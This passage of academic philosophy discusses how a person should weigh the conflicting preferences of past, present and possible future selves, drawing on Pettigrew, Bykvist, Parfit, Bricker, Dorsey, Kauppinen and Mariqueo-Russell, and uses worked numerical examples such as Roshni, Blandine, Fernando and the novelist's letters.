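Without further conditions, people could create obligations by doing unwanted favours. Suppose Nat is generous to Neil only because he wants Neil to feel obliged to do as Nat asks. Pettigrew says that Nat has made an investment, and that Neil owes him nothing. An action is a sacrifice only if it leaves the person who does it worse off, or is at least expected to. The person must neither expect compensation nor act on an intention that would bring them compensation if it succeeded. The last condition applies when Nat wants Neil to feel obliged but knows that Neil never honours his obligations.

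When the action is a sacrifice, several things affect how strong the obligation is and how much weight the preferences must get at a minimum:

| Circumstance | Strength of the obligation | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is unjust, or came about unjustly | No obligation | None |
| The person sought the benefit, or could have given it up | Stronger | Unchanged |
| The sacrifice was larger | Stronger | Higher |
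| The benefit was larger | Unclear | Unclear |

A student owes more to a benefactor who remortgaged a house to pay the fees than to a billionaire who hardly noticed the cost. Pettigrew is less sure whether the size of the benefit also affects how much is owed. If two strangers spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, you don't seem to owe more to the one who happens to find him. But it also seems wrong that you could owe someone a great deal for a tiny benefit because it took them enormous effort.

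Roshni could not have refused her education, which weakens her obligation, but her grandmother's sacrifices were large. Pettigrew concludes that she has a moderately strong obligation to give her grandmother's wish some weight, and that this is probably enough to send her to university. Blandine must also give her past selves some weight, but it may not change what she does. To illustrate, suppose that the utilities are on a common scale and that the earlier person's get weight *w* and the present person's get 1 − *w*:

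| | Present utilities | Earlier utilities | Weight at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roshni | University 5.8, no university 6 | University 9, no university 3 | About 0.03 |
| Blandine | Physics 8, band 5 | Physics 3, band 9 | About 0.33 |

Roshni's choice changes if her grandmother has more than about three per cent of the weight. Blandine would join the band only if she gave her past selves more than a third of the weight.

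The definition of a sacrifice creates a problem for both examples. If the grandmother taught Roshni so that she would go to university, Pettigrew says that she did not make a sacrifice, because Roshni's going would have been her compensation. She made one only if she wanted Roshni to have the choice of going. So the grandmother's preference that Roshni go has a claim on Roshni only if it was not her reason for teaching her. Blandine practised because she wanted to be a musician, and worked at school so that she could afford to be one. By the same reasoning, a life in music would have compensated her past selves, so they made no sacrifice either. Pettigrew avoids this by supposing that they worked hard to give Blandine a good choice when the time came. But this changes the story, and it isn't why most people train for a career. His principle therefore applies to far fewer people than the original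 example suggests.

### Giving up a value and dying with it

The two cases also differ in that the grandmother valued education until she died, whereas Blandine gave up her love of music. It is natural to think that people can disregard a value they have abandoned, even if they should respect one that somebody else never abandoned.

Pettigrew answers that we should think of Blandine as a group whose members are her selves at different times. No member ever changed its mind, because each earlier self valued music for as long as it existed, just as the grandmother valued education. He points out that people who have changed this much often say they were "a different person then".

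This answer depends heavily on a way of talking. If Blandine is the same person who made the sacrifices and received the benefits, she can presumably release herself from any debt, as a lender can forgive a loan. Parfit's view of promises suggests that she could not release herself if she had lost her psychological connection with the girl who practised. But she changed only two weeks ago and still has almost all the same memories and beliefs. Anna's husband, who lost his ideals over many years, is a much better example of someone who may no longer speak for his younger self.

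Bykvist has proposed a test under which the grandmother's wish could count even though Blandine's does not. As Sarch explains it, a preference about another time counts only if it has "full inside support", which means that the person at that other time wants the same thing for that time. Bykvist's reason is that we should respect the person's autonomy at each time. Parfit's wish to be a poet fails the test because he no longer wants to write, and Blandine's old wish to be in a band fails for the same reason. Preferences about a time after the person's death, such as the grandmother's, can pass, although a reviewer of Sarch's article found it odd to speak of inside support when nobody is there to give it.

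This test is attractive partly because it doesn't discriminate against the past. A present wish about the future also fails if the future self won't share it, so the test excludes Fernando's wish to give to charity. Sarch objects using Bricker's example of a man who is disgusted in old age by the goals of his youth. His younger self didn't share this regret, so on Bykvist's test it doesn't make his life worse. Sarch thinks that anyone who bases welfare on desires should accept that it does. Bykvist's 2022 account avoids this objection because it allows the regret to count against the life as a whole.

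### Dorsey on unfinished projects

Pettigrew's principle is closer to a moral requirement than a prudential one, as he says of most of the limits he places on weights. Dale Dorsey argues in *Prudence and past selves* (2017) that prudence itself can require people to consider their past selves. He holds that people can benefit their past selves, and that how much this matters depends on the kind of good. For some goods, people may reasonably favour the present and future, but they should treat all times alike when it comes to the success of long-term projects.

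The time-of-desire view, which Bruckner defends in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, also implies that satisfying a past desire now can benefit a person in the past. This does not change the past, just as a historian does not change it by calling an event in 1618 the start of the Thirty Years War. But even if Blandine could make her youth go better by joining the band, she might ask why she should care now.

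In Kauppinen's account, Dorsey's answer starts from the fact that long projects need the cooperation of later selves. Someone who starts knitting a sweater expects their future self to recognise the work already done and finish it. People who expect this cooperation but ignore the projects of their past selves are like those who expect others to return favours but never return any themselves. Dorsey thinks this is incompatible with what people owe to themselves.

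Kauppinen objects that Dorsey has to choose between two ideas of a self. If past and present selves are distinct, someone who ignores a past self may be unfair to another self, but she isn't failing in what she owes *herself*. If they are the same person, no special argument is needed, because her past good is her own good at another time. This seems right as a criticism of the appeal to what one owes oneself, but it doesn't remove the unfairness, and Pettigrew could accept that the unfairness is a moral matter. *Moral Duties to Past-Selves*, by Grandjean and Baehni, defends duties to past selves, partly on the ground that it is arbitrary to exclude them from morality.

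Kauppinen agrees with Dorsey that the past can matter to prudence, but gives no weight to past preferences as such. He thinks the past matters when people pursued something worthwhile and their efforts contributed to a success. The child's wish for a roller coaster ride therefore has no force at fifty, because he never did anything about it. But if someone works for years on a collection of poems and then gives up, and a friend gets the poems published, that is good for the poet, even though the poet no longer has that aim.

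Even an abandoned project can have priority over a present one. Kauppinen imagines someone who is close to a breakthrough in solar cells when a cult persuades them to fill a lake with rubbish instead. It would be better for them to finish the solar cells, unless the costs were too high. But if the two projects are equally worthwhile, Kauppinen thinks people should normally pursue their current one, because plans are useful only if people don't keep reopening them. So if music and physics are equally worthwhile, Blandine should normally choose physics. Her years of work need not be wasted. Unlike Dorsey, Kauppinen thinks people can redeem past efforts by using them for a new purpose, and her schoolwork has already won her the place to study physics.

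These views also disagree about Fernando. Suppose he never signs the form, and after he retires he wonders whether to give some of the money to charity because he once wanted to. If he never did more than want to, his wish has no force on Kauppinen's view, and it is hardly a project in Dorsey's sense. But his younger self may have gone without things for years to pay for the pension. If he did this so that his older self could spend the money freely, it was a sacrifice by Pettigrew's definition. The retired Fernando would then owe it to his younger self to give the charitable wish some weight, even though that wish was not why he saved.

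## Weighting preferences by strength and duration

Even if the retired Fernando should give some weight to his younger self's wish, he still has to work out how much. One natural measure combines how strongly and how long he holds each preference. Bricker argues that a theory of prudence needs both, and that following whichever preference a person has held longest isn't enough.

The simplest rule of this kind multiplies strength by duration and adds up the results. For two options *x* and *y*, let

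D = *d*₁[U₁(*x*) − U₁(*y*)] + … + *d*ₙ[Uₙ(*x*) − Uₙ(*y*)],

where U₁ gives the utilities of the first self, *d*₁ is the number of years for which that self exists, and so on for the others. Option *x* ranks above *y* if D is positive and below it if D is negative. If strength changes continuously, an integral over time replaces the sum. Bricker starts from the same kind of total, although he then divides it by the length of the person's life so that he can compare lives of unequal length.

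Suppose a novelist has to say in her will whether her executor should give her letters to an archive or burn them. For thirty years she mildly prefers the archive, with a strength of 2. For the last five years of her life she strongly prefers burning, with a strength of 10. Multiplying strength by duration gives 2 × 30 = 60 for the archive and 10 × 5 = 50 for burning, so the rule favours the archive, although strength alone would favour burning. If she held the later preference for more than six years, the rule would favour burning too.

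Fernando's present self prefers opting in by 8 − 6 = 2, and his retired self will prefer staying out by 9 − 2 = 7. If he holds the first preference for thirty years and the second for twenty, staying out wins by 140 to 60. Opting in would win only if he died within about eight and a half years of retiring. The right choice therefore depends on how long he will live after retiring, which he can only estimate when the form arrives.

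Philosophers disagree about whether duration should count at all. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood reports that most philosophers who base well-being on desires think stronger desires matter more, but that they agree less about whether longer ones do. Parfit finds it plausible that a desire that is someone's strongest for fifty years counts for more than one that is their strongest for five minutes, but he thinks the answer is unclear for weak desires. Multiplying strength by duration can let a weak desire outweigh a strong one if it lasts long enough. A preference of strength 0.1 held for sixty years scores 6, while one of strength 10 held for six months scores 5.

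Parfit also describes a case in which past desires may outweigh all present and future ones because they lasted longer. He imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying into a fund for it. His two strongest desires are that the city survive and that he be one of those who save it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice, with only a few years left to live. If his old desires do outweigh the rest, a self-interest theorist who weighs every desire by strength and duration must tell him to keep paying, although he will never want to again.

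A self-interest theorist could reply that people may ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but points out that the same reasoning would let them ignore future desires based on ideals they now reject. The self-interest theorist can't accept that, because the theory requires equal concern for the future. A concurrentist avoids the problem by not counting lost desires at all.

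### Adding up desires or judging the whole life

The rule adds up small wants along with large ones. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls theories that do this *summative*. They give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative number, based on the desire's strength, and the best life is the one with the highest total. *Global* theories count only people's preferences about their whole lives, or about some part of life considered as a whole. The two kinds of theory can rank lives differently because people may prefer a life in which they get less of what they want from day to day.

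To show why he prefers global theories, Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes unpleasant only if you have to wait an hour, which never happens because you have ample supplies. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day is unchanged. You would probably rather not become an addict, and you would probably always regret it if you did, but these preferences might be much weaker than the morning desires. A summative theory then implies that the drug makes your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. On a global theory the drug makes your life worse, because both before and after the first injection you would prefer not to be addicted.

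A summative theorist might try to leave out desires that people would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire. If the desire didn't count, then on this theory the pain would not be bad for them.

Parfit's objection applies to a sum that counts each morning's desire by its strength alone. Multiplying strength by duration can change the result. Suppose that the craving has a strength of 10 and lasts five minutes before the injection, while the regret has a strength of only 1 but lasts all sixteen waking hours. Multiplying strength by minutes gives the craving 50 and the regret 960, so the addiction makes the day worse. This favours the strength-times-duration rule, but it doesn't remove the objection. If the drug came from a patch, and the person craved it and got it all day, the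 craving would again outweigh the regret.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends summative theories by questioning the example. He doubts that people could strongly want an injection and keep wanting it while knowingly receiving it, yet feel no pleasure. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, seems to rule this out. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the case is much like coming to love a morning coffee. The wish not to be "addicted" then resembles the guilt a person feels about innocent pleasures after a severe religious upbringing, and it isn't obvious why such a weak wish should override the stronger daily ones.

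This reply is good if wanting something always involves finding it attractive. But people sometimes seem driven to get things that don't appeal to them. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes this merely behavioural wanting from genuine attraction. If the morning craving is only an urge to act, a summative theorist can leave it out and still count the wish to be free of pain.

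Heathwood also finds Parfit's definition of a global preference unclear. An addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, so the desire for it seems to count as global. If so, the global theory has the same problem. On the other hand, Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life, but it was surely the kind of desire a global theory should count.

A global theory has a more basic difficulty when someone's global preferences change. It handles the addiction case because the person's view of the addiction never changes. But Bricker's man, who was proud of his goals in youth and disgusted by them in old age, has two opposed global preferences about the same life. Under a global theory he ignores his smaller desires, but he still needs a rule for combining the global ones. He could weight them by strength and duration again. If he approves of his life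 with a strength of 6 for forty years and condemns it with a strength of 10 for fifteen, approval has the greater weight, 240 to 150.

### Fleeting, long-standing and fluctuating desires

Simple concurrentism weights a desire by its strength when it is satisfied and ignores how long the person has had it. Mariqueo-Russell argues that this gives too much weight to fleeting desires, too little to long-standing ones, and too much to fluctuations in strength. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer wants to finish a book, but shouting surely doesn't benefit the driver more than finishing benefits the writer. And if the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last page, the theory implies that finishing the book benefits them much less than it would have a few moments earlier.

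A simple concurrentist can reply that the strength of a desire differs from how strong it feels. The angry driver's desire may be weak even though it feels strong, and people usually don't feel their strong desire to keep their jobs. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it only makes the problem cases rarer. Some fleeting desires really are strong, and the actual strength of a desire also fluctuates.

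A further problem arises when a desire's strength changes while it is being fulfilled, as it might on a roller coaster. Heathwood has suggested treating each desire as lasting only an instant or a very brief interval, so that it has a single strength. Mariqueo-Russell objects that activities would then count far more than achievements. If an interval is one second, a ninety-minute football match contains 5,400 fulfilled desires, while reaching the summit of Everest contains one. Being glad about the summit for years afterwards could add to the climber's total, but not if the world ended just after the climb.

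In the football example, the 5,400 seconds measure how long the person has both the desire and its object, whereas the novelist's thirty years measure how long she has the preference. Mariqueo-Russell's own proposal, the *stability-adjusted* theory, uses the second kind of duration. On this theory, the value of getting what one wants depends on the desire's average strength over its lifetime, and having the desire for longer magnifies this value.

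If we simply multiply the average strength by the length, we get the strength-times-duration rule again, since an average multiplied by a length is a total. But Mariqueo-Russell recommends giving each additional year less weight than the one before, perhaps falling to nothing eventually, so that weak, long-standing desires don't overwhelm strong, brief ones. This can reverse the novelist's case:

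| How years count | Archive (strength 2, 30 years) | Burning (strength 10, 5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 60 | 50 |
| Square root of the number of years | About 11 | About 22 |
| No year after the tenth counts | 20 | 50 |

The square root and the ten-year limit are only illustrations, and Mariqueo-Russell doesn't propose a particular formula. This is a serious gap because the choice of formula can determine the outcome. The theory also needs a rule for preferences that lapse and return. Under the square-root method, two separate spells of fifteen years would score about 15 if we counted each one afresh, more than thirty unbroken years would score.

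Another objection is that, on this theory, people could benefit more by making themselves wait. If someone wants to go for a run sometime today, the evening would be better than the morning, other things being equal, because the desire will have lasted longer. Mariqueo-Russell replies that delay often has drawbacks. A thirsty person who puts off drinking also frustrates the desire to be comfortable, and a child who wants to open presents now is worse off throughout the wait. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that waiting can help when a desire can be satisfied at a wide range of times, since a whim about climbing Everest may grow into a serious ambition. But the ambition matters more there because it has become stronger and more central to the person's life. It is hard to believe that the runner gains anything just by waiting.

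The theory also treats growing and fading desires alike. A desire that rises steadily from 2 to 6 over ten years has the same average, 4, as one that falls steadily from 6 to 2, so both score 40 if every year counts equally. Some people think fulfilling the rising desire is better. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that this is because fulfilling a rising desire usually feels better and people also want to feel satisfied, so it often brings an extra benefit.

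Fading desires are a bigger problem if we add the concurrentist's condition that a person must still have the desire when what they desired happens. Mariqueo-Russell is neutral about adding it. Under this condition, a desire that was strong for fifty years keeps almost all its weight as long as a trace of it remains, then loses all of it when the trace disappears. Simple concurrentism has no such jump, because the value of fulfilling the desire falls gradually to zero as the desire weakens.

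Some philosophers avoid giving weight to fleeting desires by basing well-being on people's values instead. On Jason Raibley's view, a person benefits mainly from realising values that they stably identify with, which an outburst on the road is unlikely to express. Mariqueo-Russell objects that babies and many animals can't value anything in this sense but can still be well or badly off, so the theory needs another source of well-being for them. The theory also doesn't solve the main problem for changing selves, because Fernando may identify fully with each of his opposed preferences for decades.

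### Whether a dormant preference counts

The novelist sleeps for about a third of her life, and she doesn't think about her letters all day when she is awake. If we leave out sleep for every preference, both of her scores fall by about a third and the ranking stays the same. But leaving out all the time when she isn't thinking about a preference could change the result a great deal. Suppose she thinks about the archive for one hour a week over thirty years, and about burning the letters for one hour a day over five. The archive then gets about 1,560 hours and burning about 1,825. After multiplying by strength, burning wins by roughly 18,250 to 3,120.

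Counting dormant preferences is more natural. Mariqueo-Russell points out that someone who forgets to pay off a credit card hasn't stopped wanting to avoid the fine. If desires disappeared whenever people stopped thinking about them, people would hardly ever want to keep what they already have. If dormant preferences count, the addict's regret also lasts all day, even if the addict seldom thinks about it.

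A preference that someone has formed and stopped thinking about still differs from one they would form if asked. If the second kind counted, the novelist might have preferred the archive since childhood, before she had any letters worth keeping. The rule works better if it counts the years from when she forms the preference until she would no longer endorse it if reminded.

According to a summary of *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006), Bostrom holds the narrower view that desires have no weight if they exist only while the person is unconscious. This would exclude a wish that began and ended during a coma, but not a lifelong wish that persisted during sleep. The summary also says that he would measure duration in subjective time. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* discusses subjective time mainly in relation to pain, where it is natural to think that what matters is how long the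 pain seems to last. The case for using subjective time is weaker for a preference about one's letters, because that preference may not feel like anything.

### Comparing the strengths of different selves

So far, the examples have assumed that a strength of 10 means the same for every self. Years provide a common unit for duration, but utilities have none. Suppose that two selves exist for equally long and disagree about *x* and *y*:

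| | Option *x* | Option *y* |
|---|---|---|
| First self | 10 | 0 |
| Second self | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |
| Total with the second self's numbers doubled | 10 | 12 |

Doubling the second self's numbers doesn't change that self's preferences, but it makes *y* win instead of *x*. The person therefore can't use the sum to decide between *x* and *y* without a reason to choose one scale over the other.

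The standard way to measure utility doesn't solve this problem. As Pettigrew explains, we assign any two numbers, say 0 and 100, to the outcomes a person likes least and most. If the person is indifferent between getting some other outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the certain outcome has a utility of 70. We can use these numbers to compare one self's preferences with each other, but not with a later self's. The later self's scale would also run from 0 to 100, but only because we chose those numbers.

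Pettigrew nevertheless thinks there is something to compare. On his view, strength of desire is a real psychological quantity, which affects how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want, how much they hope for it and what they will risk for it. Gambles measure this quantity, though the measurement can be wrong. Bricker simply assumes that we can match the zeros and units of different selves' utility scales, while Pettigrew considers several ways of doing so.

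One method comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that people could put themselves in each other's place. Fernando would ask whether he would rather be his present self with the money going to charity or his retired self with the money going to his children. By ranking such combinations, and gambles between them, he could put both selves on one scale. Pettigrew objects that this kind of empathy can fail when it matters most. Someone without children may be unable to judge what it would be like for a parent to see their child lose a job. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018), Greaves and Lederman argue that preferences over such combinations make better sense than critics have supposed, but still don't offer a promising basis for comparing well-being. Fernando's two selves may also rank the combinations differently, which raises the question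 of whose ranking to use.

The *zero-one rule* gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that imagination would then change how much people value ordinary things. Suppose a man's worst outcome is at 0, a lemon ice cream at 5 and his best outcome at 10. The rule gives the ice cream 0.5. If he then imagines a worse outcome at −10, the ice cream rises to 0.75, although he likes it no better than before. The rule can also hide how strongly each self cares. If *x* and *y* are the best and worst outcomes for both selves in the table, each self prefers its favourite by 1 and they tie, even if one cares passionately and the other hardly at all. If the selves lasted for different lengths of time, duration alone would decide between them.

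Another method is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves, and use them as *fixed points*. Jacob Ross proposed this for comparing moral theories, and it seems well suited to a single person, whose tastes rarely all change at once. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, but police work would make her value conformity much more. She will still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, so the two flavours may seem to work as fixed points.

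But utilities apply to complete outcomes, which include her career as well as her dessert. If she joins the police, she will value every outcome with police work more than she does now, and every outcome with conservation work less, whatever she eats. She also cannot use the utility of "eating chocolate ice cream" on its own, because it is an average over the careers she might have while eating it. Her later self will be certain that she is a police officer, so her average will include only outcomes with police work.

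The *difference* that chocolate makes when everything else is equal may stay the same. This gives the two selves a common unit but not a common zero. Pettigrew shows that a common unit is enough when the same selves exist whichever option the person chooses. In the table, adding 100 to both of the second self's numbers would raise both totals by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged. But Aneri also needs a common zero, because she will have different later selves depending on her career. Adding 100 to the police officer's utilities would favour joining the police.

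Pettigrew's own solution, *matching intervals*, compares the change in one outcome's value over time with the difference between two outcomes at a single time. To illustrate, suppose that Aneri now gives these utilities to the four combinations:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 2 |
| Conservation | 5 | 4 |

She judges that joining the police would raise her utility for police work with chocolate from 3 to 4, an increase equal to the difference she now sees between chocolate and vanilla. She also judges that it would lower her utility for conservation work with vanilla by the same amount, from 4 to 3. If her later self's preferences among gambles yield utilities of 80 and 60 for these two outcomes, she can divide all that self's utilities by 20 to put both selves on the same scale.

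Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgements, since they need only compare differences and not the absolute strength of their desires. But one of the differences is between two selves, so Aneri still has to know how much a self with other values would care. She has to predict this before the change or remember it afterwards. If she can't imagine her later values well enough for Harsanyi's method, she probably couldn't do much better here. The method is more convincing for gradual changes, because she could compare each self with the next, but small errors would still build up. If each of ten comparisons overstated the later self's utilities by 10 per cent, the last self's utilities would be about 2.6 times too large.

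Sometimes a rough comparison is enough. In the novelist's case, the archive wins by only 60 to 50, so burning would win if her later self's numbers should be more than a fifth higher. Fernando's case, with thirty years of wanting to give and twenty years of retirement, leaves more room for error. Opting in would win only if his retired self's preferences were less than about 43 per cent of their assigned strength. The comparison also requires only a common unit, because his values will change in the same way whether or not he signs the form.

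## Preferences that depend on the choice made

Fernando will have the same two selves whether or not he signs the form. But in many larger decisions, people's later preferences depend on what they choose. Such *choice-dependent* preferences make it unclear whose preferences an aggregation rule should combine, since some of the possible later selves will never exist.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives two examples. In the first, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life they choose, they will come to prefer it to the other. In the second, someone deciding whether to marry will regret either choice. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that theirs falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If they stay single, their standards will be lower and they will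 prefer to be married.

These cases are a problem even for people who don't base well-being entirely on desires. Some philosophers think that a good life must be worthwhile as well as wanted, and use preferences only to decide between equally worthwhile lives. They still need to know which preferences to use.

### A grid of possible lives

Bykvist sets out these cases in a grid like the earlier one for periods of life. Here each row gives the attitudes a person would have in one possible life, and each column stands for a life they are judging. The signs mean the same as before, and zero stands for indifference. The career case might look like this:

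| | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes if in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

The marriage case might look like this:

| | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if married | −2 | 0 |
| Attitudes if unmarried | 8 | 6 |

To isolate the problem, Bykvist assumes that the lives are equally long and that the person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. The attitudes are about each life as a whole.

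The grid records more than preferences because favouring something differs from preferring it to the alternative. Most people prefer having no headache to having one, but they are neutral about having none and dislike having one. If satisfying a mere preference were good for people, they could improve their lives by forming wishes not to have headaches and then not having any. Bykvist therefore says getting something is good for a person if they *favour* it, meaning roughly that it attracts them, pleases them or appears to them in a good light.

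### How two plausible principles conflict

Bykvist derives a contradiction from two principles that many desire theorists would accept. The first, *World-Bound Well-Being*, is that a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while living it. The second, *Dominance*, is that if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the preferred life is better for them.

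Suppose we change the marriage case so that the person would prefer married life either way:

| | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if married | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes if unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in six steps:

1. Married life is not good for this person, because they would be indifferent to it while living it (0).
2. Unmarried life is good for them, because they would favour it while living it (6).
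3. A person can't be better off in a life that is not good for them than in one that is, so they would not be better off married.
4. Married life is therefore not better for them than unmarried life.
5. But they would prefer married life if they were married (0 against −2) and if they were unmarried (8 against 6), so by Dominance it is better for them.
6. Married life is therefore both better and not better for them.

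The first two steps use World-Bound Well-Being, and the fifth uses Dominance. None of the steps compares the strength of an attitude in one life with its strength in the other. We could multiply either row by a hundred and the contradiction would remain, so doubts about putting different selves on a common scale don't resolve it.

### Idealised, relative and actual preferences

Counting only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well may not remove the conflict, because what well-informed people want still depends on their character, which a marriage or a career can change. Also knowing their future attitudes would sometimes help. A bachelor who learns that he wouldn't favour being married once he had married may see no point in marrying. But this helps only if his wish to be married is conditional on his still having that wish later. If he thinks marriage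 is sacred whatever the spouses feel about it, he may want it anyway.

We could guarantee agreement by stipulating that ideal preferences follow whatever is objectively worth wanting. As Bykvist points out, the preferences would then be redundant. They also couldn't help someone choose between two equally worthwhile lives, because an ideal self would be indifferent between them.

One could consistently make all these judgements relative to a set of attitudes. In the changed marriage case, neither life is good relative to the married person's attitudes, and both are good relative to the unmarried person's. But this doesn't tell people what they want to know. The philosopher would learn that Oxford is better relative to the attitudes they would have in Oxford, and Sweden relative to those they would have in Sweden, which is the problem they started with.

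If we instead use the preferences people actually end up with, Oxford is better for the philosopher if they go to Oxford, and Sweden is better if they go to Sweden. Bykvist objects that a person can't use such a theory to make up their mind. They would have to know what they were going to do before they could work out what they should do, and by then they would have nothing left to decide. The theory also gives a strange result in the original marriage case. A married person would have to say that the unmarried life is better for them, but that it wouldn't be if they were living it.

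One possible fix is to accept any option that is at least as good as the others according to the preferences the person would have if they chose it. Both of the philosopher's options pass this test, but neither option in the marriage case does.

Bricker raises a further difficulty by describing a pill that turns anyone who takes it into the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave always prefers what actually happens to anything that might have happened instead. The slave's life is miserable and has negative utility even by the slave's own preferences, but the slave gives every alternative an even lower utility. If we judge all the lives by the preferences the person ends up with, taking the pill is ideally prudent.

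People rely on something like this method when they tell themselves "I'll be glad I did it". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an everyday case in which it seems sound. Someone decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she will be glad the next day. But a fourteen-year-old considering having a child could reason in the same way. She would love the child and reasonably be glad that it existed. She would also be glad if she waited, so the same reasoning supports both choices.

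Harman considers a principle that might explain why the reasoning often seems good. Under this principle, people should prefer now what they reasonably expect to reasonably prefer later, provided they won't then be in a worse position to judge. But as she notes, the principle applies only if they can already predict the later preference. The philosopher can't do that without first deciding where to live.

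Another version of the actual-preference view always uses people's actual preferences, even to judge lives they never led. This gives a stable answer. But if the philosopher went to Oxford, their Oxford preferences would determine how well they would have done as a fiddler, however different a person they would have become. This version also can't compare two possible lives of a child who was never conceived, because that child has no actual preferences.

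### Using only comparisons, or everyone's attitudes

Economists often avoid calling lives good or bad and say only that one is better than another. They could escape the contradiction by giving up World-Bound Well-Being and keeping Dominance. Bykvist replies with a case in which comparisons leave out what matters most:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in the first life | −20 | −20 |
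| Attitudes in the second life | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a person would be indifferent between two lives whichever they led, but would detest the first while living it and love the second. A theory based only on the person's comparisons between the lives implies that the two are equally good, despite this difference.

With three possible lives, Dominance can also produce a circle, just as it did with periods of life. Suppose the person would rank the lives as follows:

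| Life the person leads | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| First | Third, first, second |
| Second | First, second, third |
| Third | Second, third, first |

Each ranking is coherent, but Dominance implies that whichever life the person chose, another would be better. For example, the third life is better than the first because the person would prefer the third whichever of the two they lived.

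Adding up the columns avoids circular rankings, because it gives each life a single total based on what all the person's possible selves think of it. But we have to decide which possible selves to include. If we include every logically possible self, then for each one that favours a life, another disfavours it equally, and their attitudes cancel out. Including only the selves the person could really become is more sensible, but then an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose that whichever of two lives a person led, they would give the first 0 and the second 20. The totals are 0 for the first life and 40 for the second. Now suppose that a third life becomes available, in which they would give the first life 50 and the second 5. The totals become 50 and 45, so the first life now ranks above the second, even though the person would prefer the second whichever of those two lives they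 led.

Adding up the columns also fails to rank the loved life above the detested one, because both columns total zero. Bricker considered a rule of this kind and rejected it for a different reason. A person's possible selves include one for every mistake they might have made. Bricker called his own possible selves "a pretty shabby lot" and saw no reason to care what they would think of his life.

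### Judging each life by the person who lives it

Bykvist's solution is to use only the diagonal, which counts each possible self's attitude only towards the life that self leads. One life is better for a person than another if they would favour it more while living it than they would favour the other while living the other. In the career case, Sweden is better by 8 to 0. In the original marriage case, staying single is better by 6 to −2, even though the person would then wish they were married. These answers don't depend on what the person goes on to do. In the changed marriage case, staying single is better by 6 to 0, so Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance.

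Bricker had reached a similar view by considering a would-be philosopher who must choose between his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, and would still hate it if he became a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and a rodeo to a symphony, and be far more satisfied than if he had stayed. Bricker thinks he should go, and that what he would have felt about Wyoming if he had stayed in New York is irrelevant.

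Bykvist and Bricker fill in the diagonal differently. Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, whereas Bricker averages the utilities of all the selves within a life and then compares the averages. Bricker's view therefore treats times and possibilities differently, since it requires the selves of one life to compromise with each other but not with selves who never exist.

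Unlike the argument for the contradiction, the diagonal compares attitudes across lives. Aneri, who was choosing between the police and conservation, needed a common zero as well as a common unit, because her choice would produce different later selves. Bykvist's grid has a common zero because he treats indifference as the same point in every life. That is enough when a person would favour one life and disfavour the other. When they would favour both, they have to know which they would favour more. Bykvist relies here on the fact that people often make such comparisons, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that the strength with which a person favours something could be defined as the strength of their preference for it over something they are neutral about. Anyone who already compares the strengths of preferences across lives could then compare favourings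 too.

### McKerlie on regret

Bykvist first presented this solution in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006). In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007), McKerlie agrees with the broadest form of the solution, that when a choice will create one of two selves with conflicting preferences, prudence requires creating the one who will be better off. This leaves open what makes a self better off. McKerlie discusses a man who would prefer being married whether or not he married, but would hate his life if he married and love it if he didn't. Bykvist thinks the man should obviously stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may be assuming that comparative preferences have no weight against what people feel about the life they have.

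One way to give them some weight is to count regret. We could add up the row for each life in some way, so that a life is worse for a person if they would rather have had another. In the simplest version that Bykvist considers, the value of life *x* is

V(*x*) = U*ₓ*(*x*) − R*ₓ*,

where U*ₓ*(*x*) is the person's attitude to *x* while living it, and R*ₓ* is how much more they would favour the best alternative (zero if they would favour none more). Suppose a person would favour either of two lives by 5 while living it. In the first life they would give the alternative 2, and in the second they would give it 10. The diagonal makes the lives equally good, but with regret included the first is worth 5 and the second 0. That is an attractive result, since only in the first life does the person have what they most want.

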